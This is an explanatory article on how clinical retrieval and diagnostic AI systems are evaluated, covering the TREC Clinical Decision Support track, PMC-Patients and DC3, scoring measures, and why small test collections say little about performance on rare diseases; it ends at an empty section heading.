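# Testing clinical retrieval and diagnostic AI on diverse patients and rare diseases

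## Clinical retrieval, test collections and rare diseases

Clinical decision support software gives clinicians information or suggestions about a particular patient. Some of these programs are retrieval systems, which take a description of the patient, search a large collection of medical articles or patient records, and list the items most likely to help with a diagnosis, a test or a treatment, best match first. Researchers usually test these systems on a fixed set of patient descriptions, and some well-known sets contain only a few dozen patients. Doctors recognise several thousand rare diseases, so a set of that size must leave out nearly all of them.

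In *A large-scale dataset of patient summaries for retrieval-based clinical decision support systems*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2023) describe a patient with kidney disease, hearing loss, a suspicious family history and an unexplained low platelet count since early in life. A mutation in a single gene, MYH9, explains all of these. Roughly one person in 20,000 to 25,000 has MYH9 disease, so a doctor outside the specialty may never have seen it. When Zhao and colleagues used the patient's description to search a collection of published cases, the top result was a patient with an MYH9 mutation. Lower results included reports of Alport syndrome, another inherited disease that damages the kidneys and hearing. Zhao and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a success, so it doesn't show how often such searches succeed.

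The demonstration is an example of patient-to-patient retrieval, in which the system looks for similar patients. In patient-to-article retrieval, the system looks for research articles relevant to the patient. Zhao and colleagues built a collection for both tasks from case reports, which are published accounts of one or a few patients, usually written because the case was unusual. Their systems search about 155,000 patient summaries in the first task and 11.7 million article abstracts in the second.

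Search usually works in one of two ways. The MYH9 search used BM25, a formula that scores each document by the words it shares with the query, giving more weight to words that few documents contain and correcting for document length. BM25 does badly when the query and the document use different words for the same thing, such as "high blood pressure" and "hypertension". A dense retriever avoids this problem by using a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then ranks documents by how closely their numbers match the query's. Many systems run both and merge the rankings.

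A clinician can open the MYH9 report, compare it with the patient and order a genetic test. Software can instead add the retrieved text to a large language model's input, and the model then writes a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, pooled 15 studies and found that language models with some kind of added help put the right diagnosis first in 52.5% of cases, against 35.4% for models working alone. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the helped group also included models with extra training and models that reasoned in several steps. Nguyen and colleagues also rated every result in the pool at high risk of bias. Their most common concern was data leakage, meaning that the test cases or their answers may already have been in the models' training data.

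### How a test collection works

To compare retrieval systems, researchers need to test them on the same questions and documents and score them against an agreed answer key. A test collection provides these as test cases (patient descriptions used as queries), a fixed set of documents or records to search, and relevance judgments, which are labels recording whether an item is useful for a given case.

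The best-known medical example comes from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. TREC began a Clinical Decision Support track in 2014. In *State-of-the-art in biomedical literature retrieval for clinical cases*, Roberts, Simpson and colleagues (2015) describe how they and the other organisers built it. Physicians at the US National Library of Medicine wrote 30 short cases in the style of the notes doctors hand over at the end of a shift. Under the rules TREC (2014) gave participants, ten cases came with the question "What is the patient's diagnosis?", ten with a question about which tests the patient should receive, and ten with a question about how to treat the patient. One diagnosis case describes an eight-year-old boy with fever, cough and loose stools after a trip to Colorado, and one treatment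 case describes a 15-year-old girl with an inflamed appendix. The physicians left out the direct answer to each question, so a diagnosis case might mention tests and treatments but never the name of the disease.

The documents were 733,138 articles from a 21 January 2014 snapshot of PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical papers. For each case, a system returned a ranked list of up to 1,000 articles. Twenty-six research groups took part, and the evaluation covered 102 sets of results.

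Physicians then had to judge which articles were relevant to each case. Checking every article against every case would have meant about 22 million readings. At the one minute per article that the organisers allowed, this would take one physician, reading day and night, some 42 years. TREC therefore uses pooling. The organisers collected every article that any system had ranked in its top 20 for a case, added a 20% sample of those that appeared only between ranks 21 and 100, and gave the pool to physicians to read. This reduced the work to 37,949 judgments, or about 21 hours of reading per case. However, a later system may get no credit for finding a useful article that no 2014 system ranked highly.

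The physicians labelled each article 0 (not relevant), 1 (possibly relevant) or 2 (definitely relevant). Eight cases went to two physicians each, and Roberts and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa was 0.44 overall and ranged from 0.17 to 0.71 across individual cases. This is normal for the field, since most earlier medical evaluations had scored between about 0.4 and 0.6, but it means the relevance labels are partly a matter of opinion.

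The organisers told the physicians not to look for a single correct answer, which matters even more for rare diseases. An article earned the top label if it suggested a reasonable diagnosis given the facts in the case. A system could therefore score well on a diagnosis case by returning articles about plausible common conditions, even if the patient whose record inspired the case had something else. TREC scores measure how useful the articles are, which is a less strict test than diagnostic accuracy.

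Zhao and colleagues used citations instead of human judgment for most of their labels. An article is relevant to a patient if it cites the patient's case report or the case report cites it, and it gets the higher of two grades if it also describes patients of its own. Two patients are similar if their reports cite each other. Because this takes little labor, they could produce 3.1 million patient-article labels. However, the labels depend on what authors happened to cite, and some citations are only to background or methods.

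### What the scores mean

Suppose a system returns ten articles for the MYH9 patient, and physicians label them as follows.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose also that the whole collection contains four relevant articles for this patient, two with label 2 and two with label 1. The system has missed one of the articles with label 2.

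Precision at 10 is the share of the first ten results that are relevant. Here it is 3 out of 10, or 0.3. The order of those ten results doesn't affect it, so the score would be the same if the three relevant articles were ranked 8th, 9th and 10th.

Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. If that result is at rank 2, the score is 0.5. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of these scores over all the test cases. It suits searches where the reader stops at the first useful article.

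Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, accounts for both an article's label and its rank. It divides each label by log2(rank + 1), so an article counts for less the lower it is ranked. The article at rank 2 contributes 1/1.58 = 0.63, the one at rank 3 contributes 2/2 = 1.00, and the one at rank 7 contributes 1/3 = 0.33, for a total of 1.96. A perfect system would have ranked the four relevant articles first, starting with the two best, for a total of 4.19. Dividing 1.96 by 4.19 gives an nDCG of 0.47. TREC's main score in 2014 was an estimated version of this measure, because the physicians had read only a sample of the lower-ranked articles.

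Recall has two meanings, and studies do not always make clear which one they mean. In article search, it is the share of relevant items that the system found, here 3 out of 4 within the first ten. In diagnosis, Recall@k is the share of patients whose correct diagnosis is among the first k suggestions. If a system ranks the right disease 1st, 1st, 4th and 9th for four patients and misses it for a fifth patient, Recall@1 is 40%, Recall@5 is 60% and Recall@10 is 80%. Nguyen and colleagues included only studies that reported Recall@1, the strictest version.

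### How rare, and how many

There is no single legal definition of a rare disease. The European threshold of no more than 1 person in 2,000 is the closest to an international standard. *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases* (Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues, 2026) notes that an expert panel working with the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the same figure. Japan uses a threshold of 1 in 2,500. The United States uses a fixed limit of 200,000 patients, which becomes stricter as the population grows. That limit equalled 86 people per 100,000 when the law passed in 1983, and *The rare disease burden* puts it at about 1 in 1,500 today. An ultra-rare disease affects fewer than 1 person in a million.

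Counts of rare diseases vary with the source and with what it treats as one disease. Orphanet, a catalogue that the French medical research institute Inserm runs with an international network, listed 6,527 in July 2025, according to Lucano and colleagues, who work on it. *Unveiling the depth of the knowledge gap* counts 7,952 in an earlier version of the catalogue by including subtypes. The US National Organization for Rare Disorders lists more than 10,000 after merging several sources, but *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition* reports that the organization's experts have written full accounts of only 1,320. This limits retrieval, which can return only what somebody has written. Orphanet added 738 diseases between 2020 and 2025, and it can add a disease once the literature describes two unrelated patients.

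Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, added up the published prevalence of 3,585 rare diseases and estimated that they affect 263 to 446 million people, or 3.5% to 5.9% of the world's population. Malherbe, Odendaal and colleagues (2026), in *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet*, repeated the calculation with newer data and reached a central estimate of 394 million.

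These patients are spread very unevenly across the diseases. In the 2019 analysis, 84.5% of the diseases were ultra-rare, while 149 diseases, about 4% of the total, accounted for roughly 80% of the patients. The 390 most common diseases covered more than 98% of patients, which leaves under 2% for the other 3,195. Malherbe and colleagues found the same pattern, but they used the same catalogue and method, so their result is not an independent check. Much of the 84.5% also rests on an assumption. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues assumed a prevalence below 1 in a million for all 2,840 diseases for which the literature held only reports of individual patients or families. Some of these may be under-diagnosed, but the 2,496 known only from reports of single patients had on average about 34 published cases each worldwide, which is some evidence that they are rare.

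By this standard, the MYH9 disease is not very rare. It affects 40 to 50 people per million, which makes it at least 40 times as common as an ultra-rare disease, and it falls within the prevalence bands that contain the 390 most common rare diseases. Finding it is one of the easier rare-disease tests for a system, at least in terms of the amount of published material.

*Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays* (Faye, Crocione and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 6,507 people with rare diseases in 41 European countries. The average time from first symptoms to a confirmed diagnosis was 4.7 years, pulled up by a minority with very long waits. The median was about nine months, and a quarter of respondents waited five years or more. Nearly three quarters had at least one misdiagnosis. On average, patients took about five months to see a professional and waited another 4.3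 years after that first visit, which is when decision support might help. The analysis included only people who had received a diagnosis, so it missed those still looking for one. Surprisingly, the delay did not differ significantly between diseases with a prevalence above and below 1 in 100,000.

In the WHO Executive Board's draft resolution *Rare Diseases* (2025), member states asked WHO to look for digital and AI tools that could bring together clinical information for diagnosis. The World Health Assembly adopted the resolution in May 2025. WHO's *Global action plan on rare diseases* (2026) schedules the resulting ten-year plan for 2028.

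### The argument about small collections

The case against relying on small test collections for rare diseases has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A system's performance varies from one disease to another.
2. A score on a test collection describes performance on the kinds of case that the collection contains.
3. Small collections contain few or no cases of most rare diseases.
4. Therefore a score on a small collection cannot show how a system performs on most rare diseases.

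A system's overall score is a weighted average, S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …, where each s is the system's average score on one disease and each w is that disease's share of the test cases. If a disease has no test cases, its weight is zero, so the system could fail every patient with that disease without changing S.

If systems performed about equally well on every disease, 30 cases of any kind would give a rough guide to their performance. The most direct evidence on whether performance varies comes from running similar systems on test sets with different mixtures of disease. In the pooled results of Nguyen and colleagues, Recall@1 was 52.0% on one family of test sets and 21.7% on another that had a larger share of ultra-rare diseases. The sets differ in other ways too, so rarity may not account for the whole gap. Retrieval experiments on larger and more varied collections also provide evidence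 on this question.

A defender of small collections could most easily dispute the second premise. BM25 only counts words and learns nothing about any disease, so its performance on appendicitis may be a fair guide to its performance on the MYH9 disease. Zhao and colleagues wrote that TREC's small set of patients may limit how far its results generalise to other conditions, but they offered this as a reason for building a larger collection and did not test it. Better evidence comes from experiments that exclude certain diseases, hospitals or ancestries from a system's training data and then test on them, and from studies of real clinic patients.

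For the third premise, the prevalence figures show what would happen if collections sampled patients at random. Thirty people drawn from everyone in the 2019 analysis would include, on average, fewer than one with any of the 3,195 less common diseases. In practice, organisers choose their cases, and case reports lean heavily towards the unusual, so a collection could contain far more rare disease than a clinic does. Only an audit of the actual collections can show whether it does.

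The conclusion limits what the scores can show, but it does not predict that systems will do badly on rare diseases. A rare disease might even be easier to find than a common one if its symptoms form a distinctive combination, such as low platelets and deafness. The obvious remedy is prevalence-stratified evaluation, which Nguyen and colleagues recommend and which reports results separately for diseases in different bands of prevalence. That requires enough cases in each band, and the third premise allows for either a few or none. Performance can't be measured in a band with no cases, and in a band with only a few, the reliability of the measurement depends on how much scores vary from case to case. In TREC 2014 they varied so much that Roberts and colleagues would not draw broad conclusions even about diagnosis, test and treatment questions, which had ten cases each.

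## What a small set of cases can show statistically

A test score can help show which of two systems is better on average, how good one system is in absolute terms, and how good it is for a kind of patient who barely appears in the test. Thirty cases will usually separate a good system from a very poor one, but they give only a rough estimate of a system's absolute score. Adding cases makes a comparison or an average more precise, but it helps measure performance on a missing disease only if some of the new patients have that disease.

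### The spread of scores in TREC 2014

Roberts and colleagues ranked the 26 groups in the 2014 track by each group's best set of results. The winner averaged 0.267 over the 30 cases on the estimated version of nDCG, where 1 is perfect, and the tenth-place group averaged 0.195. The winner's average was almost 40% higher than the 12th-place group's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

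The test was a paired t test, which uses the difference between two systems' scores on each case. It computes t = √n × d / s, where n is the number of cases, d is the average difference and s is the standard deviation of the differences, which measures how much they vary from case to case. With 30 cases, t has to exceed about 2.05 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The gap between first and 12th place was about 0.075 and was not significant, so s must have been at least 0.2, nearly three times the gap. If the differences followed a bell curve, the 12th-placed system would have beaten the winner on at least a third of the cases. Roberts and colleagues give the example of a system that ranks first on one case, 14th on the next and eighth on a third.

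The systems' ranking also depended on the measure. The top system on nDCG ranked fourth on precision at 10 and ninth on R-precision, which is precision at the rank equal to the number of relevant articles. Some of the few significant differences may be due to chance. The 26 systems make 325 pairs, and about 16 of those pairs would pass the 5% threshold even if all the systems were equally good.

The absolute scores were no more certain. Roberts and colleagues took the median score across all systems for each case. Over the ten diagnosis cases, these medians averaged 0.173 with a standard deviation of 0.155, which gives a standard error of 0.155/√10 = 0.049. With ten cases, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.26 standard errors either side of the average, from roughly 0.06 to 0.28.

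This interval describes the typical system, because it is calculated from medians. The interval for any single system would probably be wider, since each system does unusually well on some cases and unusually badly on others. The calculation treats the ten cases as a random draw from a larger supply of similar ones, although physicians wrote them for the purpose. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many. Estimating the average to within 0.03 would take about 100 diagnosis cases.

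The test-choice cases averaged 0.111, which was worse than the diagnosis cases, but the gap of 0.06 could easily be chance because its standard error is 0.05. Roberts and colleagues had only ten cases of each type and did not conclude that test questions are inherently harder.

The relevance labels also add noise, since the physicians' kappa was only 0.44. For a 56-year-old woman who is short of breath three weeks after a mastectomy, one physician marked 133 articles as relevant, another marked 15, and they agreed on 14. A system that returned ten articles chosen at random from the longer list would have a precision of 1.0 by the first physician's labels and, on average, about 0.1 by the second's. For a young woman with fatigue, hair loss and weight gain, the two counts were 622 and 131.

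Label error matters more for absolute scores than for comparisons, since two systems tested on the same case are scored against the same labels and share much of the error. The choice of cases is the larger problem. *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* lists documents, assessors and cases as sources of random noise in retrieval experiments and names cases as the main one.

### How many cases a comparison needs

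Researchers have argued for half a century about how many cases a test collection needs. *Topic set size design* (Sakai, 2015) quotes advice from 1975 that fewer than 75 cases "are of no real value", that 250 is the minimum and that some purposes need more than 1,000. Most collections since then have had 50 to 100.

Voorhees and Buckley (2002), in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, estimated how often a different set of cases of the same size would reverse a conclusion. Guiver, Mizzaro and Robertson (2009), in *A few good topics*, set out the procedure:

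1. Draw two separate sets of cases, of the same size, at random from a larger collection, and treat one of them as the truth.
2. For every pair of systems, note the gap between their scores on the "true" set and whether the other set puts them in the opposite order.
3. Repeat this with 10,000 pairs of sets.
4. For each size of gap, work out how often the order flipped.

The method needs two separate sets of cases, so each set can contain at most half the collection. Voorhees and Buckley computed error rates directly for sets of up to 25 cases and extrapolated for larger sets. The rates were higher than they had expected, and they advised particular care with small sets.

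Later work started from the other end and asked how many cases a researcher needs to detect a difference of a given size. The answer depends on the risk of announcing a difference that does not exist, usually 5%, and on power, the chance of detecting a difference that does exist, usually 80%. It also depends on the effect size Δ, which is the true average difference between the systems divided by the standard deviation of the differences. With the usual settings, the approximation that Sakai uses comes to

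n ≈ ((1.96 + 0.84) / Δ)² + 1.92.

Sakai finds that detecting an effect size of 0.5, which statisticians call medium, with 80% power takes at least 34 cases. Detecting a small effect size of 0.2 takes about 200. The gap between first and 12th place in TREC 2014 had an effect size of at most 0.37. If that gap was real, an evaluation would need about 60 cases to detect it reliably, twice as many as TREC had.

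In *Fewer Topics?*, Roitero, Culpepper and colleagues applied Sakai's methods to four general TREC collections. They measured average precision, which also runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system ranks relevant documents early. The table shows how many cases are needed to compare two systems at the usual settings.

| True gap in average precision | Cases needed, across the four collections |
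|---|---|
| 0.20 | 16 to 26 |
| 0.10 | 58 to 95 |
| 0.05 | 225 to 373 |

Thirty cases are enough to detect the largest of these gaps but too few for the others. Stricter settings raised the requirement to as many as 706 cases, and comparing all the systems in an evaluation with one another raised it to as many as 3,446. The estimate was often larger than the collection. These figures don't transfer directly to the clinical track, which had a different main measure, and Sakai found that the number of cases needed varies greatly between measures.

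*Understanding and Predicting Characteristics of Test Collections in Information Retrieval* (Rahman, Kutlu and Lease, 2020) reviews recommendations for the number of test cases, which start at 25 and include 150 from *Statistical Power in Retrieval Experimentation* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2008). Webber and colleagues also found that, for the same amount of reading, an experiment has more statistical power when assessors judge a few documents for each of many cases than when they judge many documents for each of a few cases. In 2014, TREC collected 37,949 judgments for 30 cases, or about 1,265 per case. The same number of judgments would have covered 150 cases at about 250 each, but someone would have had to write another 120 cases. Webber and colleagues considered adding cases until a difference becomes detectable, which saves effort but biases the experiment towards finding one.

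Rahman and colleagues varied the number of cases in one TREC collection between 50 and 249 and saw no improvement in its reusability, meaning how fairly it ranks a system whose own results did not help to build the pool of judged documents. Deeper judging did improve it. This is compatible with extra cases increasing power, the ability to detect a real difference between two systems, because reusability is a different quality. Deeper judging improves reusability by making a new system less likely to lose credit for a relevant document that nobody has judged. Rahman and colleagues note that they tried only one collection and no set smaller than 50, so their result has little bearing on a set of 30.

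### Small sets that rank systems well

The strongest support for small collections comes from research on which cases to use. Guiver and colleagues took 50 cases and 96 sets of results from a 1999 TREC evaluation. For each possible subset size, they searched for the cases on which the systems' average scores best matched their averages on all 50. Average scores on the best six cases had a correlation of 0.95 with those on the full set. Matching that correlation took 22 cases when they were chosen at random and 41 with the worst possible choice.

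A search through that many subsets will turn up some that match by accident, so Guiver and colleagues tested the best subsets on new data. They chose subsets using half of the systems and tried them on the other half, where the chosen subsets still beat average ones in almost every comparison. They also split the cases into two groups of 25. The single best case from one group predicted the systems' scores on the other group with a correlation above 0.75, and a random set needed nine cases to match it. The good subsets were more than collections of individually good cases, and they seemed to work because their cases complemented each other.

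Roitero and colleagues repeated the search on larger collections, the biggest with 1,153 cases. There, a random 5% to 10% of the cases, or roughly 60 to 115, was on average enough to rank the systems much as the full set did. But a badly chosen subset could distort the ranking far more than the earlier work had suggested. Roitero and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. One subset of 250 cases had a τ of −0.68 against the full set, which means the systems came out in nearly the opposite order. Another, of about 500 cases, had a τ of around 0. Such subsets are extremely rare, and the researchers were looking for them, but they show that a large number of cases doesn't by itself guarantee a reliable ranking.

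In two of the collections, the best and worst subsets of 100 cases shared about 40 cases, so changing the other 60 was enough to make a faithful ranking misleading.

Small subsets can also miss significant differences between systems, even when they rank the systems well. Roitero and colleagues compared significance tests on the best subsets with tests on the full sets. The subsets rarely produced a significant difference that the full set lacked, but they missed many that the full set had.

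All of this work evaluates a subset by how well it reproduces the ranking of systems on a larger set, which is a different goal from measuring performance on rare diseases. The larger set must already exist, with every case judged, so a subset can't cover a condition that the larger set leaves out. If none of the 50 cases has MYH9 disease, none of the best six will have it either.

Rankings also don't show failures that all the systems share. Suppose every system scores 0 on a particular rare-disease case. Removing that case raises all the averages by the same proportion and leaves the order unchanged, so a search for the smallest set of cases that gives the right order can drop it, even though a doctor would consider it one of the most important cases in the collection.

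Roitero and colleagues had a related problem when they chose subsets by grouping similar cases and taking one from each group. This worked only slightly better than random choice. They suspected the largest group was the reason, because it usually held 75% to 90% of the cases and therefore dominated the overall average. A subset that gave the small groups equal weight moved away from that average. They remark that the "worst" cases, which rank systems differently from the majority, may be the most interesting. If systems behave unusually on rare diseases, patients with those diseases could easily be among these cases.

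### The chance of including a rare disease

Suppose 5% of patients have a rare disease, a figure within the estimated range for the general population. A random sample of 30 patients would then include 1.5 with a rare disease on average, and the chance that it includes none is 0.95³⁰, or 21%.

The chance of including a particular disease is much lower. If a disease affects a share p of patients, the chance that at least one of n random patients has it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about n × p when that product is small. For a disease that affects 1 in 100,000 patients, the chance with 30 patients is about 0.03%.

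| Frequency of the disease | Chance that 30 random patients include it | Random patients needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 1.5% | 6,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.15% | 60,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.003% | 3,000,000 |

The prevalence of MYH9 disease is close to that in the second row. All the rows assume that patients are drawn from the general public, but people who see a specialist about unexplained symptoms are more likely to have a rare disease. Even if a 1-in-100,000 disease were ten times as common among them, a set of 30 would have only about a 0.3% chance of including it.

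Organisers can avoid these odds by choosing rare cases on purpose, but a small set can still cover only a few of the known rare diseases. Thirty cases, each with a different rare disease, would cover less than 0.5% of the 6,527 in the Orphanet catalogue, and 1,000 such cases would cover about 15%.

### Zero failures and the rule of three

A system that gets every test case right may still fail on others. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect score. That rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

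After 30 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. The upper limit is about 1% after 300 such cases and 0.1% after 3,000. These figures come from dividing three by the number of cases, an approximation that is inaccurate for very small sets. The exact formula gives 26% for ten cases, 63% for three and 95% for one. A test set with no cases of a disease puts no upper limit on the failure rate for that disease.

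The bound applies only to the overall failure rate for the mix of patients tested. If 5% of patients have a rare disease, a system that diagnoses every common disease correctly and misses every rare one would have an overall failure rate of 5%, well inside the 10% limit. On 30 random cases, it would get a perfect score 21% of the time, because that is how often such a set contains no rare disease. Another 34% of the time, the set would contain exactly one, and the system would score 29 out of 30. More than half of such evaluations would therefore find at most one error, even though the system fails every patient with a rare disease.

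A random set of several hundred cases would nearly always include some rare-disease patients, so it would expose a system that fails on rare diseases in general. But a system that fails only on one disease affecting 1 in 100,000 patients would almost certainly get a perfect score on 30 random cases, and would still get one about 97% of the time on 3,000.

### Size and diversity

Testing on more cases reduces the error from random sampling, but not the error from differences between the patients in the test and the patients in the clinic.

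Suppose a system finds the right diagnosis for 90% of patients with common diseases and 30% of patients with rare ones. In a referral clinic where a fifth of the patients have rare diseases, its true success rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. If the developers test it only on common diseases and it scores 90%, the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 100% with 30 cases and from about 89% to 91% with 3,000. Both estimates are 12 points too high for this clinic, and the larger test's narrow interval makes the error harder to suspect.

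When the number of cases is fixed, covering more diseases leaves less evidence about each one. Thirty patients with MYH9 disease and no failures would support a failure rate below 10% for that disease, but every other disease would be untested. If the thirty patients each had a different rare disease, a success on one patient would still be compatible with a failure rate as high as 95% for that patient's disease.

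The varied set can still support a conclusion about rare diseases as a group. If the 30 diseases are drawn at random from the Orphanet catalogue and the system makes no mistakes, its average failure rate across the catalogue is probably below 10%. Random sampling, which opinion polls also use, is the best reply to the complaint that nobody can test thousands of diseases one by one. But a system that missed every patient with any of about 600 of the diseases would still have a 5% chance of passing. By the same rule, bringing the bound for ultra-rare diseases down to 1% would take about 300 ultra-rare cases without a failure.

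Testing a system on several patients with the same disease gives less information about rare diseases in general than testing it on the same number of independent cases, because its results for patients with the same disease tend to be alike. Ten patients for each of 30 diseases make 300 cases. If ρ is the correlation between results for patients with the same disease, these give about as much information as 300 / (1 + 9ρ) independent cases. That is 300 when ρ is 0, about 55 when ρ is 0.5, and 30, the number of diseases, when ρ is 1 and the system always succeeds or always fails on a given disease.

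Every interval and bound here assumes that the cases were drawn at random from the relevant population. Roitero and colleagues note that researchers do not usually pick test cases that way, and that even a full collection may not resemble the population of all possible cases. They even suggest that "all test collections are suspect". Neither TREC's cases nor Zhao and colleagues' case reports are a random sample, so these calculations can't determine how much rare disease they contain.

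## What the test collections contain

Finding out how much rare disease a test collection contains requires looking at its patients. TREC's clinical track ran from 2014 to 2016 with 30 cases a year, and the public dataset *Open Patients* reproduces all 90 case descriptions.

### The 90 TREC cases

Physicians wrote the cases for 2014 and 2015. For 2016, the organisers switched to real patients' admission notes, which doctors and nurses write in the first hours of a hospital stay. Physicians picked the notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital (TREC, 2016).

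The invented cases also began with real records. In one example from Roberts and colleagues, the sources included a 62-year-old woman who had trouble swallowing, along with diabetes, two lung diseases, hepatitis C and depression. Another was a 59-year-old man with a narrowed oesophagus, whose biopsy showed cancer. The physicians turned them into a 52-year-old smoker and heavy drinker who has lost 25 pounds and finds it harder and harder to swallow, and left out the woman's other illnesses. Roberts and colleagues wanted the cases to be more typical than the ones doctors publish, though still hard enough to justify a literature search.

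*DC3* (Eickhoff, Gmehlin and colleagues, 2019) described TREC's patients as a general intensive-care population "with relatively common indications". The intensive-care description fits only the 2016 patients. Earlier cases include a woman who wants advice on preventing osteoporosis and 14 aid workers planning a trip to the Amazon. The conditions are mostly common, however. Of the 60 cases that physicians wrote, three look like a blood clot in the lungs, two like an underactive thyroid and two like smoker's lung disease.

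Counting the rare diseases is harder, because most of the cases come without a diagnosis. According to NIST's *Proceedings* for 2015 (NIST is the standards institute that runs TREC), the organisers supplied diagnoses that year for the test and treatment cases, in a second round of the task. *Open Patients* has only the descriptions. Ten of the 90 descriptions name, or clearly point to, a disease that is rare in Europe and North America:

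- Two young children have the signs of Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels.
- Five other patients appear to have Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, rabies, trichinosis (a parasite that people catch from undercooked meat), an inherited condition that fills the bowel with polyps, and an acquired disorder that destroys red blood cells.
- Three patients have a rare disease that their doctors already know about: an immune deficiency, an unusual mixed leukaemia and a scarring lung disease of unknown cause.

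This count is approximate because it is based only on the descriptions, without the official diagnoses or a check against Orphanet's catalogue. A looser standard would also include the young woman with lupus, a disease close to the 1-in-2,000 threshold, and perhaps the patient who seems to have rheumatic fever.

Ten of TREC's 90 patients (11%) have a rare disease, compared with 3.5% to 5.9% of the general population. But these ten patients have only nine of the 6,527 diseases in the Orphanet catalogue, and most of the nine appear in any general medical textbook. The many diseases that only a few specialists have seen are missing. A search might help a doctor recognise the rare disease in seven of the ten patients, but seven cases are too few to support a separate score.

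The cases are also uneven by age. Thirteen of the 60 invented patients are under 18, but the only child among the 30 real patients of 2016 is a premature newborn. Nineteen of those 30 are 65 or older, counting one described only as "elderly". Only six of the 90 descriptions mention race; three of those patients are African American and three are white.

### MIMIC and DC3

MIMIC-III, the source of the 2016 notes, holds the records of about 59,000 intensive-care admissions between 2001 and 2012. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, has discharge summaries for 146,000 patients from the same hospital. Neither is a full test collection, because nobody has labelled which articles or other patients are relevant to each record. Researchers use them because very few hospitals can publish patient records.

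Zhao and colleagues found that more than 60% of MIMIC-IV patients had hypertension. The average age was 58.7, half the patients were between 45 and 74, and none were children. A collection this large will include some rare diseases by chance. If its patients were a random sample of the public, about seven of them would have MYH9 disease, which affects about one person in 20,000. But the chance of finding even one patient with a given disease that affects one in a million would be less than 15%. The diagnoses in the records are billing codes, so a patient whose rare disease nobody recognised will appear under other codes.

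Eickhoff and colleagues built DC3 to fill a gap in test collections for difficult cases. It contains 31 cases from Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* published as a series of diagnostic puzzles between 2013 and 2018. Each case is divided into 6 to 25 notes, in the order in which the doctors learned the information, with the confirmed diagnosis kept separate. Eickhoff and colleagues included every case the journal had published in the series.

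The cases in DC3 are difficult, but not all are rare. They include Wilson's disease, an inherited build-up of copper, and an inherited form of insensitivity to male hormones. They also include an overdose of the heart drug digoxin and a patient with gallstones and an inflamed gallbladder, one of the most common reasons for abdominal surgery. Sixteen of the 31 patients had infections, including measles, tuberculosis and a tapeworm cyst in the liver. Eickhoff and colleagues point out that such diagnoses are uncommon in hospitals in developed countries but can be more frequent in large parts of the developing world. Whether DC3 counts as a collection of rare diseases therefore depends partly on where the reader works.

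In DC3, software marked an article as relevant if its title or abstract mentioned any of the patient's final diagnoses. The number of relevant articles per case ranges from 121 to 219,540. The patient with the most has a very rare brain infection caused by an amoeba, but the final diagnoses also include old sarcoidosis, narrowed coronary arteries and a kidney tumour. Articles about coronary disease therefore count as relevant, so a system could do well on this case without finding any articles about the infection.

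### How Zhao and colleagues built PMC-Patients

PMC-Patients, which Zhao and colleagues built from published cases, has the most patients of these collections. They started from the 3.18 million articles that were in PubMed Central in January 2022 under licences that allowed redistribution of the text. They included articles not labelled "case report" because they had noticed many good patient descriptions in other kinds of article. A program then processed the articles in three steps.

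1. Triggers are search patterns that spot a likely patient description. One pattern looks for section titles such as "Case Report". Another looks for phrases such as "The second patient", which show that a section describes several people.
2. Extractors copy out the text. If the section describes one patient, the program takes all of its paragraphs. If it describes several, the program cuts the section at the phrases that introduce each new patient. It never splits a paragraph.
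3. Filters remove bad candidates. The program drops any text shorter than ten words, any text with more than 3% non-English characters, and any text that does not give both the patient's age and sex.

The first two steps produced 198,846 candidates, and 167,034 of them passed the filters. They came from about 141,000 articles, fewer than one in 20 of those the program searched.

To check the results, two senior medical students marked up 500 articles by hand and found 604 patients. The program's choice of text scored 91% against the final agreed version on F1, a measure that falls when the program misses text or includes text it shouldn't. Each student working alone scored 97%. The program got the patient's age and sex right almost every time. About 1% of the "patients" are animals, because veterinary reports pass the same tests. Keeping only articles with the official "Humans" index term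 would have removed them, but three quarters of the summaries come from articles without index terms, and Zhao and colleagues preferred the larger collection.

The PMC-Patients program copies whole sections of articles and, unlike TREC's physicians, does not remove the answer from each case. The case section usually follows the patient through the whole admission, so a summary can include the name of the disease, the treatment and the outcome. That is acceptable for finding similar patients, but it makes the search easier than it would be for a doctor who does not yet know the diagnosis.

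### How diverse PMC-Patients is

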